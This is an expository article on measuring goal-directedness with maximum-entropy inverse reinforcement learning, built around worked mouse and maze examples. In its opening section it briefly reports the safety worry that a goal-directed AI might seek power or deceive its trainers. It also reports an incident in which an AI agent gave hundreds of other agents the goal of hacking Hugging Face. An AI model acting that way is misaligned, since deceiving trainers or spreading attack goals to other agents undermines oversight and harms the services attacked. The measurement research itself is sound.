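# Measuring goal-directedness with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and why the measure needs a model of the environment

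## What does it mean to score a policy by the reward that best explains it?

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how well the pursuit of a goal explains what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure, which can apply to an animal, a robot or a computer program. Computing MEG means searching a set of candidate goals for the one that best predicts the system's actions, then calculating how much better that prediction is than blind guessing. Each candidate goal is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation the system could be in. The mathematics comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which researchers infer rewards from behaviour.

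Much of the demand for such a number comes from people who study the risks of advanced AI. Their arguments tend to start from a system with a goal that nobody intended. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, describe the usual worry that the system might seek power to reach its goal, or deceive the people training it so that they leave the goal alone. A system without goals could still do damage, but this argument would not apply to it. So it matters whether a given machine has goals, and the everyday word "goal" is too loose to settle that. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, wants definitions of goals and beliefs precise enough to measure. He cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Another AI agent, not a human, had given them that goal.

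### One step in a corridor

A mouse stands on the middle square of a corridor three squares long. Cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end, and the mouse knows which. The episode ends after the mouse takes one step. MacDermott and colleagues use a similar mouse as their running example, and it is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means where the mouse and the cheese are. The *actions* are a step left and a step right. The *dynamics*, or transition function, give the probability of each next state for each current state and action. A step left puts the mouse on the left square with probability 1 on a dry floor, but perhaps 0.9 on a slippery one. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, such as stepping towards the cheese with probability 0.8. A *reward* assigns a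 number to each state, or to each state-action pair, such as +1 for having the cheese and −1 for not having it. A *trajectory* is the record of one run, such as "cheese on the left, mouse in the middle, step left, mouse with cheese".

States, actions, dynamics and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An MDP with a single step is very easy to solve. In a maze, the mouse moves many times and rewards add up along the trajectory, so finding the policy with the highest expected total reward takes planning. For example, the mouse may need to step away from the cheese to get around a wall.

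### Which goal, and how much

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a reward and a program learns a policy that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a policy, or trajectories from it, and looks for a reward that explains them. Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They thought a machine might learn a skill by inferring what an expert is trying to achieve, and a scientist might discover what reward a natural system is optimising.

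The problem has no unique answer. In the corridor, a reward of +10 for cheese and 0 for no cheese favours the same steps as +1 and −1. A reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the mouse's. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats IRL algorithms as different principles for choosing one reward from all those that fit. According to Gleave and Toyer (2022) in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the most popular is maximum causal entropy IRL, which MacDermott and colleagues adapted.

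An IRL algorithm will return some reward for almost any behaviour, including that of a mouse that tosses a coin before each step. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) pointed out in *Agents and Devices* that inferring a system's intentions leaves open whether it is an agent at all. MacDermott and colleagues similarly distinguish IRL, which is about *which* goal a system is optimising, from MEG, which is about *to what extent* it can be seen as optimising a goal. For example, cheese is the best-fitting reward both for a mouse that goes to the cheese every time and for one that goes four times in five, but their MEG scores are 0.69 and 0.19 respectively.

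Changing the question also makes the ambiguity of IRL mostly harmless. When several rewards predict the behaviour equally well, they give the same score, so there is no need to choose among them.

### Why prediction is the test

The link between having a goal and being predictable comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he considered someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could trace the electricity through the circuits (the physical stance) or follow the program line by line (the design stance), but neither is practical for a good chess computer. It works better to find the best move, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expect the computer to make it. This is the *intentional stance*, in which one treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicts that it will do what is rational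 given them. The prediction doesn't depend on whether the computer really has desires.

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) went further in *True Believers*, holding that a believer is nothing more than a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably. Under this definition, clams count as believers and thermostats marginally do. The definition applies to a system "whatever its innards", in the words of *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), which makes it useful for studying neural networks whose internals nobody can read.

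Dennett tested whether the definition excludes anything by applying it to the lectern in his lecture room. He imagined that it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to remain there. A rational lectern would then stay put, as the real one does. He disqualified the lectern because the prediction added nothing. Everyone already knew what it would do, and he had tailored its beliefs and desires to fit. Attributing a goal must therefore improve on what one could have predicted without it. A score built on the stance needs a baseline for comparison and some protection against goals tailored to fit the behaviour.

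Some philosophers doubt that any such score is objective. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that it can only indicate how well a formal model fits the system being modelled. The modeller decides whether to model the mouse as seeking this cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and the score depends on that decision. Dennett answered part of this objection by arguing that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works once adopted is a matter of fact. That seems right, but the modeller still has to choose which goals to try, and two modellers who choose differently can get different scores for the same mouse without either making a mistake.

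### Putting a number on a prediction

Suppose an observer who thinks the mouse is after cheese assigns a probability to each action before the mouse moves. The observer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the action the mouse takes. The highest possible score is 0, for a probability of 1. A probability of 0.5 scores −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 scores −4.6. The unit is the *nat*, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

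Logarithms are useful here because the probability of a sequence of actions is a product, and its logarithm is a sum, so scores add up from step to step. Logarithmic scoring also penalises overconfidence heavily, and an observer gets the best average score by stating the probabilities with which the mouse really acts. Here are the scores of different forecasts for the mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time.

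| Forecast probability of a step towards the cheese | Average score (nats) | Gain over guessing (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | −0.93 | −0.24 |
| 1 | −∞ | −∞ |

The bottom row shows that "it wants cheese, so it will always go to the cheese" is useless as a forecast, because nothing the mouse does later can make up for a single mistake. The forecast derived from the reward has to allow for mistakes, so MEG uses *soft-optimal policies*, which favour better actions but don't always take the best one.

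The last column measures gain over *uniform guessing*, which gives every available action the same probability. The scores would be hard to interpret without a baseline, because a uniform guess scores −0.69 with two actions and −1.39 with four. Uniform guessing is also the natural forecast for someone who knows the options but not the goal. A gain of zero means that attributing the goal did not improve the prediction, as with the lectern.

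For a single decision among n actions, the gain splits into parts:

average gain = ln n − H(π) − KL(π ‖ q)

Here π is the system's actual policy and q is the forecast. The entropy H(π) measures how random the actions are. KL(π ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise from believing q when the true policy is π. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. For the 80% mouse and the forecast of 0.8, the score is 0.69 − 0.50 − 0 = 0.19. A score can therefore be low because the behaviour is too random for any forecast to predict well, or because it is regular in a way that none of the candidate rewards captures.

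MacDermott and colleagues interpret the gain as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. So 0.19 nats from a single step is weak evidence, but it accumulates. After ten independent runs, the forecast typically assigns the mouse's record about seven times the probability that guessing does.

However, uniform guessing is a weak baseline. A clockwork toy that always rolls left in the corridor scores 0.69, the same as the most single-minded mouse, because a reward for being on the left square predicts its movement perfectly. Dennett would have predicted the toy's behavior from the design stance, without attributing goals to it.

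### Other ways to measure it

Orseau and colleagues compare the goal-based explanation with a stronger alternative. They compute the probability that a system is an "agent", described by what it optimises, rather than a "device", described by a direct rule from inputs to outputs. In their informal discussion, a falling stone counts as a device because Newton's laws explain its curved path more easily than a wish to reach the ground does. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, instead define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Their test gives a yes-or-no answer and does not measure degree.

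Xu and Rivera compare two ways of drawing a policy at random. They score a policy by how much more likely it is to come from drawing a reward and then solving for near-optimal behaviour than from the other method. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Everitt and colleagues, compares a model's performance with what its separately measured capabilities would allow, so a system with limited capabilities can still get the highest score if it makes full use of them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also addresses the concern that consistent failure may show a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal, and adds an examination of the model's internal representations.

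### Tailored rewards and hidden passages

Two difficulties recur throughout the subject. The first, which the lectern illustrated, is that if the observer may use any reward, including one that rewards the system for doing exactly what it does, then every policy can be explained very well and the score can't distinguish between them. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved a similar result in their own formal version of Dennett's idea, showing that every system has an interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though possibly a trivial one. MacDermott and colleagues respond by restricting the *reward class*, the set of rewards the observer may consider, for instance to rewards that depend on states and not on actions. If the only rewards allowed are those that depend on whether the system gets the cheese, the clockwork toy's score drops from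 0.69 to 0, because it reaches the cheese no more often than a coin-tosser would.

The other difficulty is that we can't predict behaviour from a reward without knowing what the actions lead to. Suppose the mouse still always steps towards the cheese, but both exits from the middle square now lead through hidden passages to the left end of the corridor. Its choice no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so a reward for cheese doesn't help predict which way it steps, and the score falls from 0.69 to 0. An observer who saw only the mouse's first movements could not tell which score was right.

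The observer needs a model of the environment even more when the mouse is in a maze. To judge whether a turn was good, the observer must know where the other turns would have led, including those the mouse never takes. This is why MacDermott and colleagues say that one cannot compute MEG from observational data alone and must be able to run other policies in the environment.

Even an accurate model of the environment may be the wrong one to use, because the agent may be acting on a mistaken one. Levine imagines a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the customer's address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. An observer with the correct map would look for a reward that favours pizza on highways, while one with the drone's map would see an ordinary delivery. Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goal and world model, so choosing between them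 requires further assumptions. Dennett had already listed misinformation among the things that a chess computer's opponent must allow for when predicting it.

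## How does a reward become a prediction, and the prediction a score?

An observer with a candidate reward and an accurate map can work out what a perfect reward-seeker would do. But the forecast also has to allow for mistakes, so the observer needs a rule for turning a reward into probabilities. The rule should assume as little as possible beyond the hypothesis that the mouse is after cheese. MacDermott and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes put forward in 1957. Under this principle, the observer picks the most random probability distribution that agrees with what is known.

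### The most random mouse that does this well

In the one-step corridor, let the reward be +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese. The observer assumes only that the mouse earns some average reward, not that it is optimal. If the average is 0.6, the mouse reaches the cheese 80% of the time (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6). Many policies would achieve this. For example, the mouse could reach the cheese 80% of the time whichever side it is on, or it could reach it every time on the left and 60% of the time on the right. The first policy has higher entropy, so the maximum-entropy principle selects it.

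For a single decision, the general calculation is short. The observer wants the probabilities π(a) that maximise the entropy −Σ π(a) ln π(a), subject to two constraints: the average reward Σ π(a) r(a) must equal a given number u, and the probabilities must add up to 1. The standard method (Lagrange multipliers) gives each constraint a multiplier, here β for the reward and μ for the sum, and sets the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

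−ln π(a) − 1 + β r(a) + μ = 0

Solving for π(a) shows that it must be proportional to exp(β r(a)). Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π_β(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ_b exp(β r(b))

This is the soft-optimal policy for one decision. The multiplier β started as a device for enforcing the constraint, but it has a useful meaning of its own, and it is called the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the best action, and with a negative β it favours worse ones. In the corridor, the odds of going to the cheese are exp(2β) to 1. The 80% mouse has odds of 4 to 1, so its β is half of ln 4, which is ln 2, or about 0.69. (The best possible score in the corridor is also 0.69, but that is a coincidence.)

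An observer who knows the dynamics and a policy's average reward, but nothing else about the policy, should predict its actions using the most random policy that earns the same reward. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, proved that this forecast has the best worst-case logarithmic score.

The corridor shows why. An observer who forecasts 0.8 on both sides averages −0.50 with either mouse, because both mice reach the cheese 80% of the time. An observer who guesses that the mouse is the lopsided one, and so forecasts 1 on the left and 0.6 on the right, averages −0.34 if that guess is correct. But if the mouse ever misses the cheese on the left, this observer's score is −∞.

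### Whose randomness counts

With several steps, it is less obvious what "most random" should mean, because the states vary as well as the actions. Ziebart and colleagues use *causal entropy*, a quantity from the theory of communication channels with feedback:

H(A‖S) = Σ_t H(A_t | S_1, …, S_t, A_1, …, A_{t−1})

Each term measures how random one action is, given only what has happened before the agent takes it. In an MDP, where the policy depends only on the current state, the sum is the expected total of −ln π(a_t | s_t) over a run.

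Each action should be predicted only from the states up to that point because, as Ziebart and colleagues point out, an agent in a random environment doesn't know the later states when it acts. They also note that conditioning on the later states can only reduce the uncertainty about the action. For example, if the mouse ended up on the left square of a dry corridor, it must have stepped left, so no uncertainty remains, even if the mouse chose by tossing a coin.

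One could also maximise the entropy of the whole trajectory, states and actions together. Gleave and Toyer show that this entropy is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions, which measures the randomness of the environment. An agent can increase this second term by choosing actions whose outcomes are uncertain, so a forecast that maximises trajectory entropy is biased towards such actions.

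Suppose a mouse has two levers, and neither has anything to do with food. One always turns on a green light. The other turns on a red or a blue light with equal probability. The most random distribution over the three possible trajectories gives each a probability of 1/3, so the mouse would be expected to press the second lever two times out of three. Maximizing causal entropy instead gives the sensible answer of one half.

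The same fault appears outside reinforcement learning. Janzing (2021), in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, notes that ordinary maximum entropy gives more probability to causes that leave more options open for their effects, as though something had chosen the causes on purpose. This is a bad property for any statistical method, but especially for one meant to find out whether a system acts on purpose.

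### The risky shortcut

An earlier method of Ziebart's, from 2008, made the probability of a whole trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward. When each action has only one possible outcome, this is the same as the causal version, as Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019) note in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When outcomes are random, the natural extension is to multiply this exponential by the transition probabilities. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) observe in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that this amounts to adding the logarithm of each transition's probability to the reward. An unlikely outcome then lowers the total, but a large enough reward can outweigh it.

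Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100. The shortcut is worth −49.5 on average, so an agent trying to maximize its expected reward should not take it.

With β = 1 and no discounting of later rewards, the trajectory calculation gives the safe path a weight of e, or 2.72. The lucky shortcut has half that weight, 1.36, and the unlucky shortcut has half of exp(−100), which is practically zero. Dividing by the total gives the safe path a probability of 2/3 and the lucky shortcut 1/3. The calculation therefore predicts that the agent will take the shortcut a third of the time and be lucky every time it does. Under the causal soft-optimal policy, the agent takes the shortcut with a probability of about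 10⁻²².

The trajectory and causal versions differ in how they value an action with several possible outcomes. In the notation of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), with the temperature set to 1, the trajectory version uses ln E[exp(V)], where V is the value of the next state. This overweights unlikely good outcomes and comes to 0.31 for the shortcut. The causal version uses the ordinary average, E[V], which is −49.5 for the shortcut.

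*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) traces the error to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics as well as its own actions, subject to a penalty. A sensible agent with even a little of this influence would remove the rare disasters from its risky options. The remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed and optimise only the policy.

Choosing the wrong forecast would seriously distort a measure of goal-directedness. Suppose a careful agent always takes the safe path, which is optimal under the reward. The trajectory forecast gives that path a probability of at most 2/3 for any value of β, so the agent's score could never exceed 0.29 nats. Under the causal forecast, the score approaches 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two actions. The trajectory method would therefore give the agent a lower score for not gambling.

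### Planning with mistakes

The remaining task is to find the soft-optimal policy over many steps, which for a given β is the policy that maximises the causal entropy plus β times the expected reward. We can find it by working backwards from the last decision, using a fact about logarithms.

Suppose each action a carries a number x(a), and the policy also earns a bonus for randomness. For any probabilities p,

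Σ_a p(a) [x(a) − ln p(a)] = ln Σ_a exp(x(a)) − KL(p ‖ q), where q(a) ∝ exp(x(a))

The best choice is p = q, which makes the divergence zero, so the most one can attain is ln Σ exp(x(a)).

At the last decision, x(a) is just β times the reward. At earlier decisions, x(a) also includes the best total attainable from the next state onward, averaged over the states the action could lead to. This gives the *soft value recursion*:

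Q_t(s, a) = β r(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′)

V_t(s) = ln Σ_a exp(Q_t(s, a))

π_β,t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

The soft value V_t(s) is the highest attainable sum, from state s onward, of β times expected reward plus causal entropy. It is zero after the last step. Q_t(s, a) is the same quantity once the agent has committed to action a. MacDermott and colleagues divide both by β, which rescales the values but doesn't change the policy.

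The recursion is called "soft" because ln Σ exp is a smooth approximation of the maximum. It gives 10.00005 for two actions worth 10 and 0, and 0.69 for two actions worth 0. Ziebart and colleagues note that replacing ln Σ exp with an ordinary maximum turns the recursion into value iteration, the textbook method from 1957 for finding an optimal policy.

### A junction

A small maze with two decisions illustrates the recursion. From the starting square A, "right" leads to square B and "left" leads to a dead end, H. From B, "up" reaches the goal G and earns a reward of 1, while "down" earns nothing. H also has two actions, and neither earns anything. All actions are deterministic.

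We set β = 1 and work backwards from the end. At B, the two actions are worth 1 and 0, so the soft value is ln(e + 1) = 1.313, and the probability of going up is e/(e + 1) = 0.731. At H, both actions are worth 0, so the soft value is ln 2 = 0.693. That value comes entirely from randomness, since no reward is available there.

At A, going right is worth 1.313 and going left is worth 0.693. The soft value of A is ln(exp(1.313) + exp(0.693)) = 1.744, and the probability of going right is exp(1.313 − 1.744) = 0.650.

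The agent picks the better action less reliably at A than at B. At B, the better action is worth one unit more than the other. At A, going right is better by only 0.620, because the agent might still go down at B, which makes reaching B less valuable.

The same calculation with other values of β gives a range of forecasts from one reward:

| β | Goes right at A | Goes up at B | Reaches G | Causal entropy (nats) |
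|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.406 | 0.269 | 0.109 | 1.324 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.386 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.731 | 0.475 | 1.268 |
| 3 | 0.913 | 0.953 | 0.870 | 0.529 |

Each row of the table describes the most random behavior that reaches G as often as that row shows. Because each action has a certain outcome, we can check the table against the trajectory formula. There are four possible runs, one with reward 1 and three with reward 0, so at β = 1 the successful run has probability e/(e + 3) = 0.475.

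Under a soft-optimal policy, extra options add value even when they are useless, which is why the dead end H has a value of 0.693. If H had only one action, its soft value would be 0, and the probability of going right at A would rise from 0.650 to 0.788, even though the goal would be the same.

Mai and colleagues make a related complaint. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes, two of which are the same except for a very short stretch. The standard model gives each route a probability of 1/3. Mai and colleagues expect real drivers to treat the overlapping pair as nearly one route, so the probabilities should be closer to 1/2 for the separate route and 1/4 for each of the overlapping ones.

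MEG avoids this case because MacDermott and colleagues give every state at a given step the same number of actions. The separate route then gets a duplicate exit to match the split in the other road, so its probability becomes 1/2. This convention also makes uniform guessing the most random policy. But it makes the forecast, like the baseline, depend on the modeller's list of actions.

### From the forecast to MEG

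MacDermott and colleagues take as candidate forecasts the most random policy for each average reward that some policy could earn, so the candidates cover every level of competence at pursuing the reward. They prove that in an MDP each level has exactly one such policy, and that it is the soft-optimal policy for some β, including the limits of plus and minus infinity. Choosing the best forecast therefore means choosing a single number, β.

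For a run of T decisions with n actions each, *known-reward MEG* is

MEG_R(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_t ( ln π_β,t(a_t | s_t) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The expectation is over runs of the actual policy π. The term ln π_β is the score of the soft-optimal forecast, and ln(1/n) is the score of a uniform guess.

For the 80% mouse, the best β is ln 2, because it makes the forecast match the mouse's real probabilities. The score is then 0.19, as before. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the forecast keeps improving as β rises, and the score approaches the maximum of 0.69.

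When the observer has only recorded runs, an average over the record replaces the expectation. MacDermott and colleagues call this an unbiased estimate, which is true for a fixed β, but choosing the best β on the same record pushes the estimate up. With a single recorded step, a coin-tossing mouse, whose true score is 0, always appears to score 0.69. The mouse went either to the cheese or away from it, and an infinite β of one sign or the other predicts that step perfectly. With ten recorded steps, the average overestimate shrinks to about 0.05, and it disappears as the record grows.

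Often the observer has no particular reward in mind. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but doesn't know in which direction. *Unknown-reward MEG* is the highest known-reward MEG over a whole class of rewards 𝓡:

MEG_𝓡(π) = max_{R in 𝓡} MEG_R(π)

An agent that always turns left at the junction and then acts at random scores 0.29 for a reward at G. It scores 0.69 for a reward at H, because that reward predicts the turn perfectly but not the random choice that follows. If the class contains only these two rewards, the agent's unknown-reward MEG is 0.69, and being at H is the best-fitting goal. Adding rewards to the class can raise the score but never lower it.

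### What changes the score and what doesn't

Rewards have no natural unit, so a measure of goal-directedness should give the same score however the observer scales or shifts them. MEG has this property, and the proof is short.

Let R₂ = aR₁ + b, with a not equal to zero. A policy earns u on average under R₁ exactly when it earns au + b on average under R₂. So fixing the average of one reward fixes the average of the other, and the most random policy under that constraint is the same for both. The two rewards therefore have the same set of candidate forecasts and the same best score. Multiplying the reward by ten divides the best value of the rationality parameter β by ten.

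MEG also has a lower and an upper bound. It can't fall below 0, because β can always be set to 0, which reproduces the uniform guess. A policy that acts uniformly at random scores exactly 0, because the uniform guess already matches its true probabilities and no forecast can do better.

The maximum score is T ln n for T choices among n actions. A uniform guess has a log probability of −T ln n, and no forecast can have a log probability above zero, so no forecast can beat the guess by more than T ln n. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal one. The maximum grows with the size of the problem, from 0.69 for one choice between two actions to 13.9 for ten choices among four. MacDermott and colleagues see this as natural, since a longer task offers more opportunities for evidence to appear, but it means that a raw score of 5 could be very high in one environment and low in another.

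As with the hidden passages, the score is 0 whenever the actions cannot affect the reward. Every policy then earns the same average reward, so the most random policy that earns it is the uniform one, which predicts the actions no better than chance. This holds even when the actions correlate with the reward. Someone who takes an umbrella on every rainy day and leaves it at home on every dry one scores 0 for a reward that depends only on whether it rains.

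The number a in the proof of scale invariance can be negative, so a reward and its opposite always give the same score. Because β can be negative, a mouse that runs away from the cheese every time gets 0.69 for the reward "cheese", the same as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance on a reward is to be an accident, and failing every time is as unlikely to be an accident as succeeding every time.

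A perfect minimiser scores as high as a perfect maximiser when its task is equally demanding. In the corridor the two mice have equal scores because there is one way to succeed and one way to fail. At the junction there are three ways to miss G and one way to reach it. The agent that always goes right and then up scores 2 ln 2 = 1.39, the maximum for two choices between two actions. The agent that always turns left never reaches G, but the most random way to do that spreads its probability evenly over three of the four possible runs, so the agent scores only 2 ln 2 − ln 3 = 0.29 for avoiding G.

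For anyone who finds it strange to call the fleeing mouse goal-directed towards cheese, MacDermott and colleagues offer a signed variant. It multiplies MEG by the sign of

E_π[R] − E_uniform[R]

so a policy that earns less than random action gets a negative score. The fleeing mouse then scores −0.69 and the left-turning agent −0.29. They keep the unsigned version in their paper for simplicity. With the signed variant, multiplying the reward by a negative number flips the sign of the score, so only positive rescaling leaves it unchanged.

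### Why not use the older formula?

Ziebart developed maximum causal entropy to predict and imitate behaviour, not to score it. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) applied it to taxi drivers' routes, using more than 100,000 miles of driving data, and to people walking indoors.

The method starts from a list of features of the behaviour, such as the distance driven on motorways. It then finds the most random policy whose average for each feature matches the observed average. Each feature's constraint has a multiplier, which one can read as that feature's weight in a reward. For a single decision, the policy gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of the weighted sum of its features.

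Allowing for mistakes mattered in practice. Ziebart and colleagues generated five flights of a simulated helicopter by adding noise to the actions of a controller built for hovering, then used two methods to learn from the flights. One method looked for a cost function that made the flights optimal. It did badly because no optimal flight under any cost function matched the demonstrated features. The other method, maximum causal entropy, produces a policy that is guaranteed to match the average performance of the demonstrations even when they are clumsy.

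In the original method, the weights come from fitting the data, so their overall size already reflects how reliably the agent acts, whereas a reward that the observer supplies has an arbitrary size. Putting that reward directly into this formula in place of the weighted features fixes β at 1, and doubling the reward then has the same effect as doubling β. This is a problem for measuring goal-directedness, although researchers who use neural networks as rewards often make a similar substitution.

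Here is what happens to the forecast, and to its average score for two different mice, when the observer uses the cheese reward of +1 and −1 and then doubles it:

| Forecast | Probability of a step to the cheese | Score, mouse that always gets the cheese | Score, 80% mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward used directly | 0.881 | −0.13 | −0.53 |
| Doubled reward used directly | 0.982 | −0.018 | −0.82 |
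| Best β for each mouse | 1 or 0.8 | 0 | −0.50 |

MacDermott and colleagues report the figures −0.13 and −0.018 and conclude that the mouse would look more goal-directed towards the doubled reward. Those figures fit a mouse that always gets the cheese. For the mouse in their main worked example, which gets it 80% of the time, doubling the reward instead makes the forecast worse, leaving it an eighth of a nat worse than a blind guess. The objection to the older formula still holds, because a change of units alters the answer in both cases.

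MEG removes the problem by constraining only the average of the reward in question and letting β vary. Mai and colleagues use the same constraint, with a multiplier λ in place of β, but to recover rewards. Constraining only this average also lets MEG handle rewards that are not weighted sums of features, with the same maximum-entropy justification. Gleave and Toyer note that the original method loses that justification when the reward is nonlinear, although it still seems to work well in practice.

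### The log-probability identity

The soft value at the start of a run contains enough information to score a policy without adding up its forecasts action by action. From the recursion, the log-probability of each action is

ln π_β,t(a_t | s_t) = β r(s_t, a_t) + E[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) | s_t, a_t] − V_t(s_t)

Now add this up over a run and average over many runs. Each step contributes the average soft value of the next state, and the following step subtracts it again. Everything cancels except the rewards and the soft value of the starting state:

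E_π[ Σ_t ln π_β,t(a_t | s_t) ] = β E_π[ Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) ] − V_1(s_1)

The expected log-probability of the policy's actions equals β times its expected reward minus the soft value of the starting state, V_1(s_1). If the starting state varies, the average soft value over starting states replaces V_1(s_1).

The identity holds in the junction example. For the agent that always goes right and then up, the reward is 1, and at β = 1 the soft value of A is 1.744, so the identity gives a log-probability of 1 − 1.744 = −0.744. Multiplying the probabilities of the two actions gives 0.650 × 0.731 = 0.475, whose logarithm is also −0.744.

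Known-reward MEG therefore depends on the policy only through its average reward. For example, an agent that goes right with probability 0.9 and then up with probability 0.8 reaches G 72% of the time, as does an agent that always goes right and then goes up with probability 0.72. Both therefore score 0.49, although the second is much more predictable to someone who knows its habits. That regularity doesn't raise its score because the reward gives no reason to expect mistakes at B but not at A.

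There is a neat way of reading the score, too. Raising β a little adds the real policy's average reward to the right-hand side of the identity and subtracts the soft-optimal policy's average reward. The best β is therefore the one at which the two are equal. At that point the right-hand side is minus the causal entropy of the soft-optimal policy, which gives

MEG_R(π) = T ln n − (causal entropy of the most random policy with the same average reward)

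So MEG is the minimum amount of randomness an agent must give up to do this well. To reach G 72% of the time, an agent must give up at least 0.49 of the 1.39 nats available at the junction. Choosing uniformly at random reaches G 25% of the time, so every policy with that success rate scores 0.

The cancellation works only if the next states in the data come from the dynamics the observer used for planning. At the junction every outcome is certain, so the identity holds for a single run. When outcomes are random, it holds on average, and Gleave and Toyer caution that it is an approximation for a finite set of recorded runs.

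The gap can be large in a single run. Suppose the agent with the risky shortcut takes it once and gets lucky. At β = 1 the soft value of the start is very close to 1, so the right-hand side is 1 − 1 = 0, as if the action had been certain. The action's real log-probability was −50.5. If the agent had been unlucky, the right-hand side would have been −100 − 1 = −101. The average of 0 and −101 is −50.5, so over many runs the errors cancel and the identity is correct. If the observer has the wrong odds for the shortcut, the errors don't cancel, however many runs there are.

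## How is the best reward found, and what does the search cost?

In the corridor, a line of algebra gives the best β for a known reward. Most environments have no such formula, so MacDermott and colleagues use gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves a number in the direction that raises the score. Their algorithm starts from some β and a step size α, and repeats three steps:

1. Run the soft value recursion for the current β to get the soft-optimal policy.
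2. Subtract that policy's average total reward from the observed policy's average total reward.
3. Add α times the difference to β.

When β stops changing, the algorithm returns the soft-optimal policy's average gain over uniform guessing.

The difference in step 2 is the slope of the score with respect to β, by the log-probability identity. β should rise if the observed policy earns more than the soft-optimal one, because the forecast then understates the policy's competence, and fall if it earns less.

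Take the junction agent that reaches G 72% of the time. Starting from β = 0 with a step size of 4, the search goes as follows:

| β | Soft-optimal policy reaches G | Difference from 0.72 | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.470 | 0 |
| 1.880 | 0.686 | 0.034 | 0.483 |
| 2.016 | 0.715 | 0.005 | 0.486 |
| 2.038 | 0.719 | 0.001 | 0.486 |

The search computes the observed average of 0.72 only once, but it needs a new planning pass for every row because the soft-optimal policy changes with β. The step size also affects whether β settles. With a step size of 20, β jumps to 9.4, falls to 3.8 and then to −0.5, and never settles.

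### Why there is only one peak

The score is a concave function of β, meaning that its slope never increases as β rises. Gradient ascent on β therefore can't get stuck on a low peak, as it can when a function has several peaks.

For any one policy, the expected reward and the causal entropy are fixed, so β times the expected reward plus the entropy, plotted against β, is a straight line whose slope is the expected reward. At each β, the soft value of the starting state is the height of the highest line. As β rises, the highest line comes from policies with higher expected reward, so it gets steeper and the soft value curves upwards. The score is a straight line minus the soft value, so it curves downwards. Gleave and Toyer set out the same structure for several reward weights at once.

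For the 72% agent, the slope is 0.72 − exp(β)/(exp(β) + 3). As β increases, the slope falls steadily from 0.72 towards −0.28 and crosses zero once, at β = 2.043. With a sensible step size, the search reaches this value from any starting point.

### When the best β is infinite

An agent that always goes right and then up earns the highest possible reward. The soft-optimal policy earns slightly less at every finite β, so the slope stays positive and β rises forever. The score still converges, and at the junction it falls short of its limit by ln(1 + 3 exp(−β)), which is 0.02 nats at β = 5 and 0.00014 at β = 10. The steps shrink as β grows, so the score converges slowly. With a step size of 4, the shortfall is about 0.0025 after 100 steps and 0.00025 after 1,000.

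This happens only when the observed policy earns the highest or lowest possible reward, and one can then calculate the limit directly. Ordinary planning finds the best actions in each state, or the worst if the policy earns the lowest reward. Running the soft recursion on those actions alone, with every reward set to zero, gives the causal entropy of the most random policy that uses only those actions. The score is T ln n minus that entropy.

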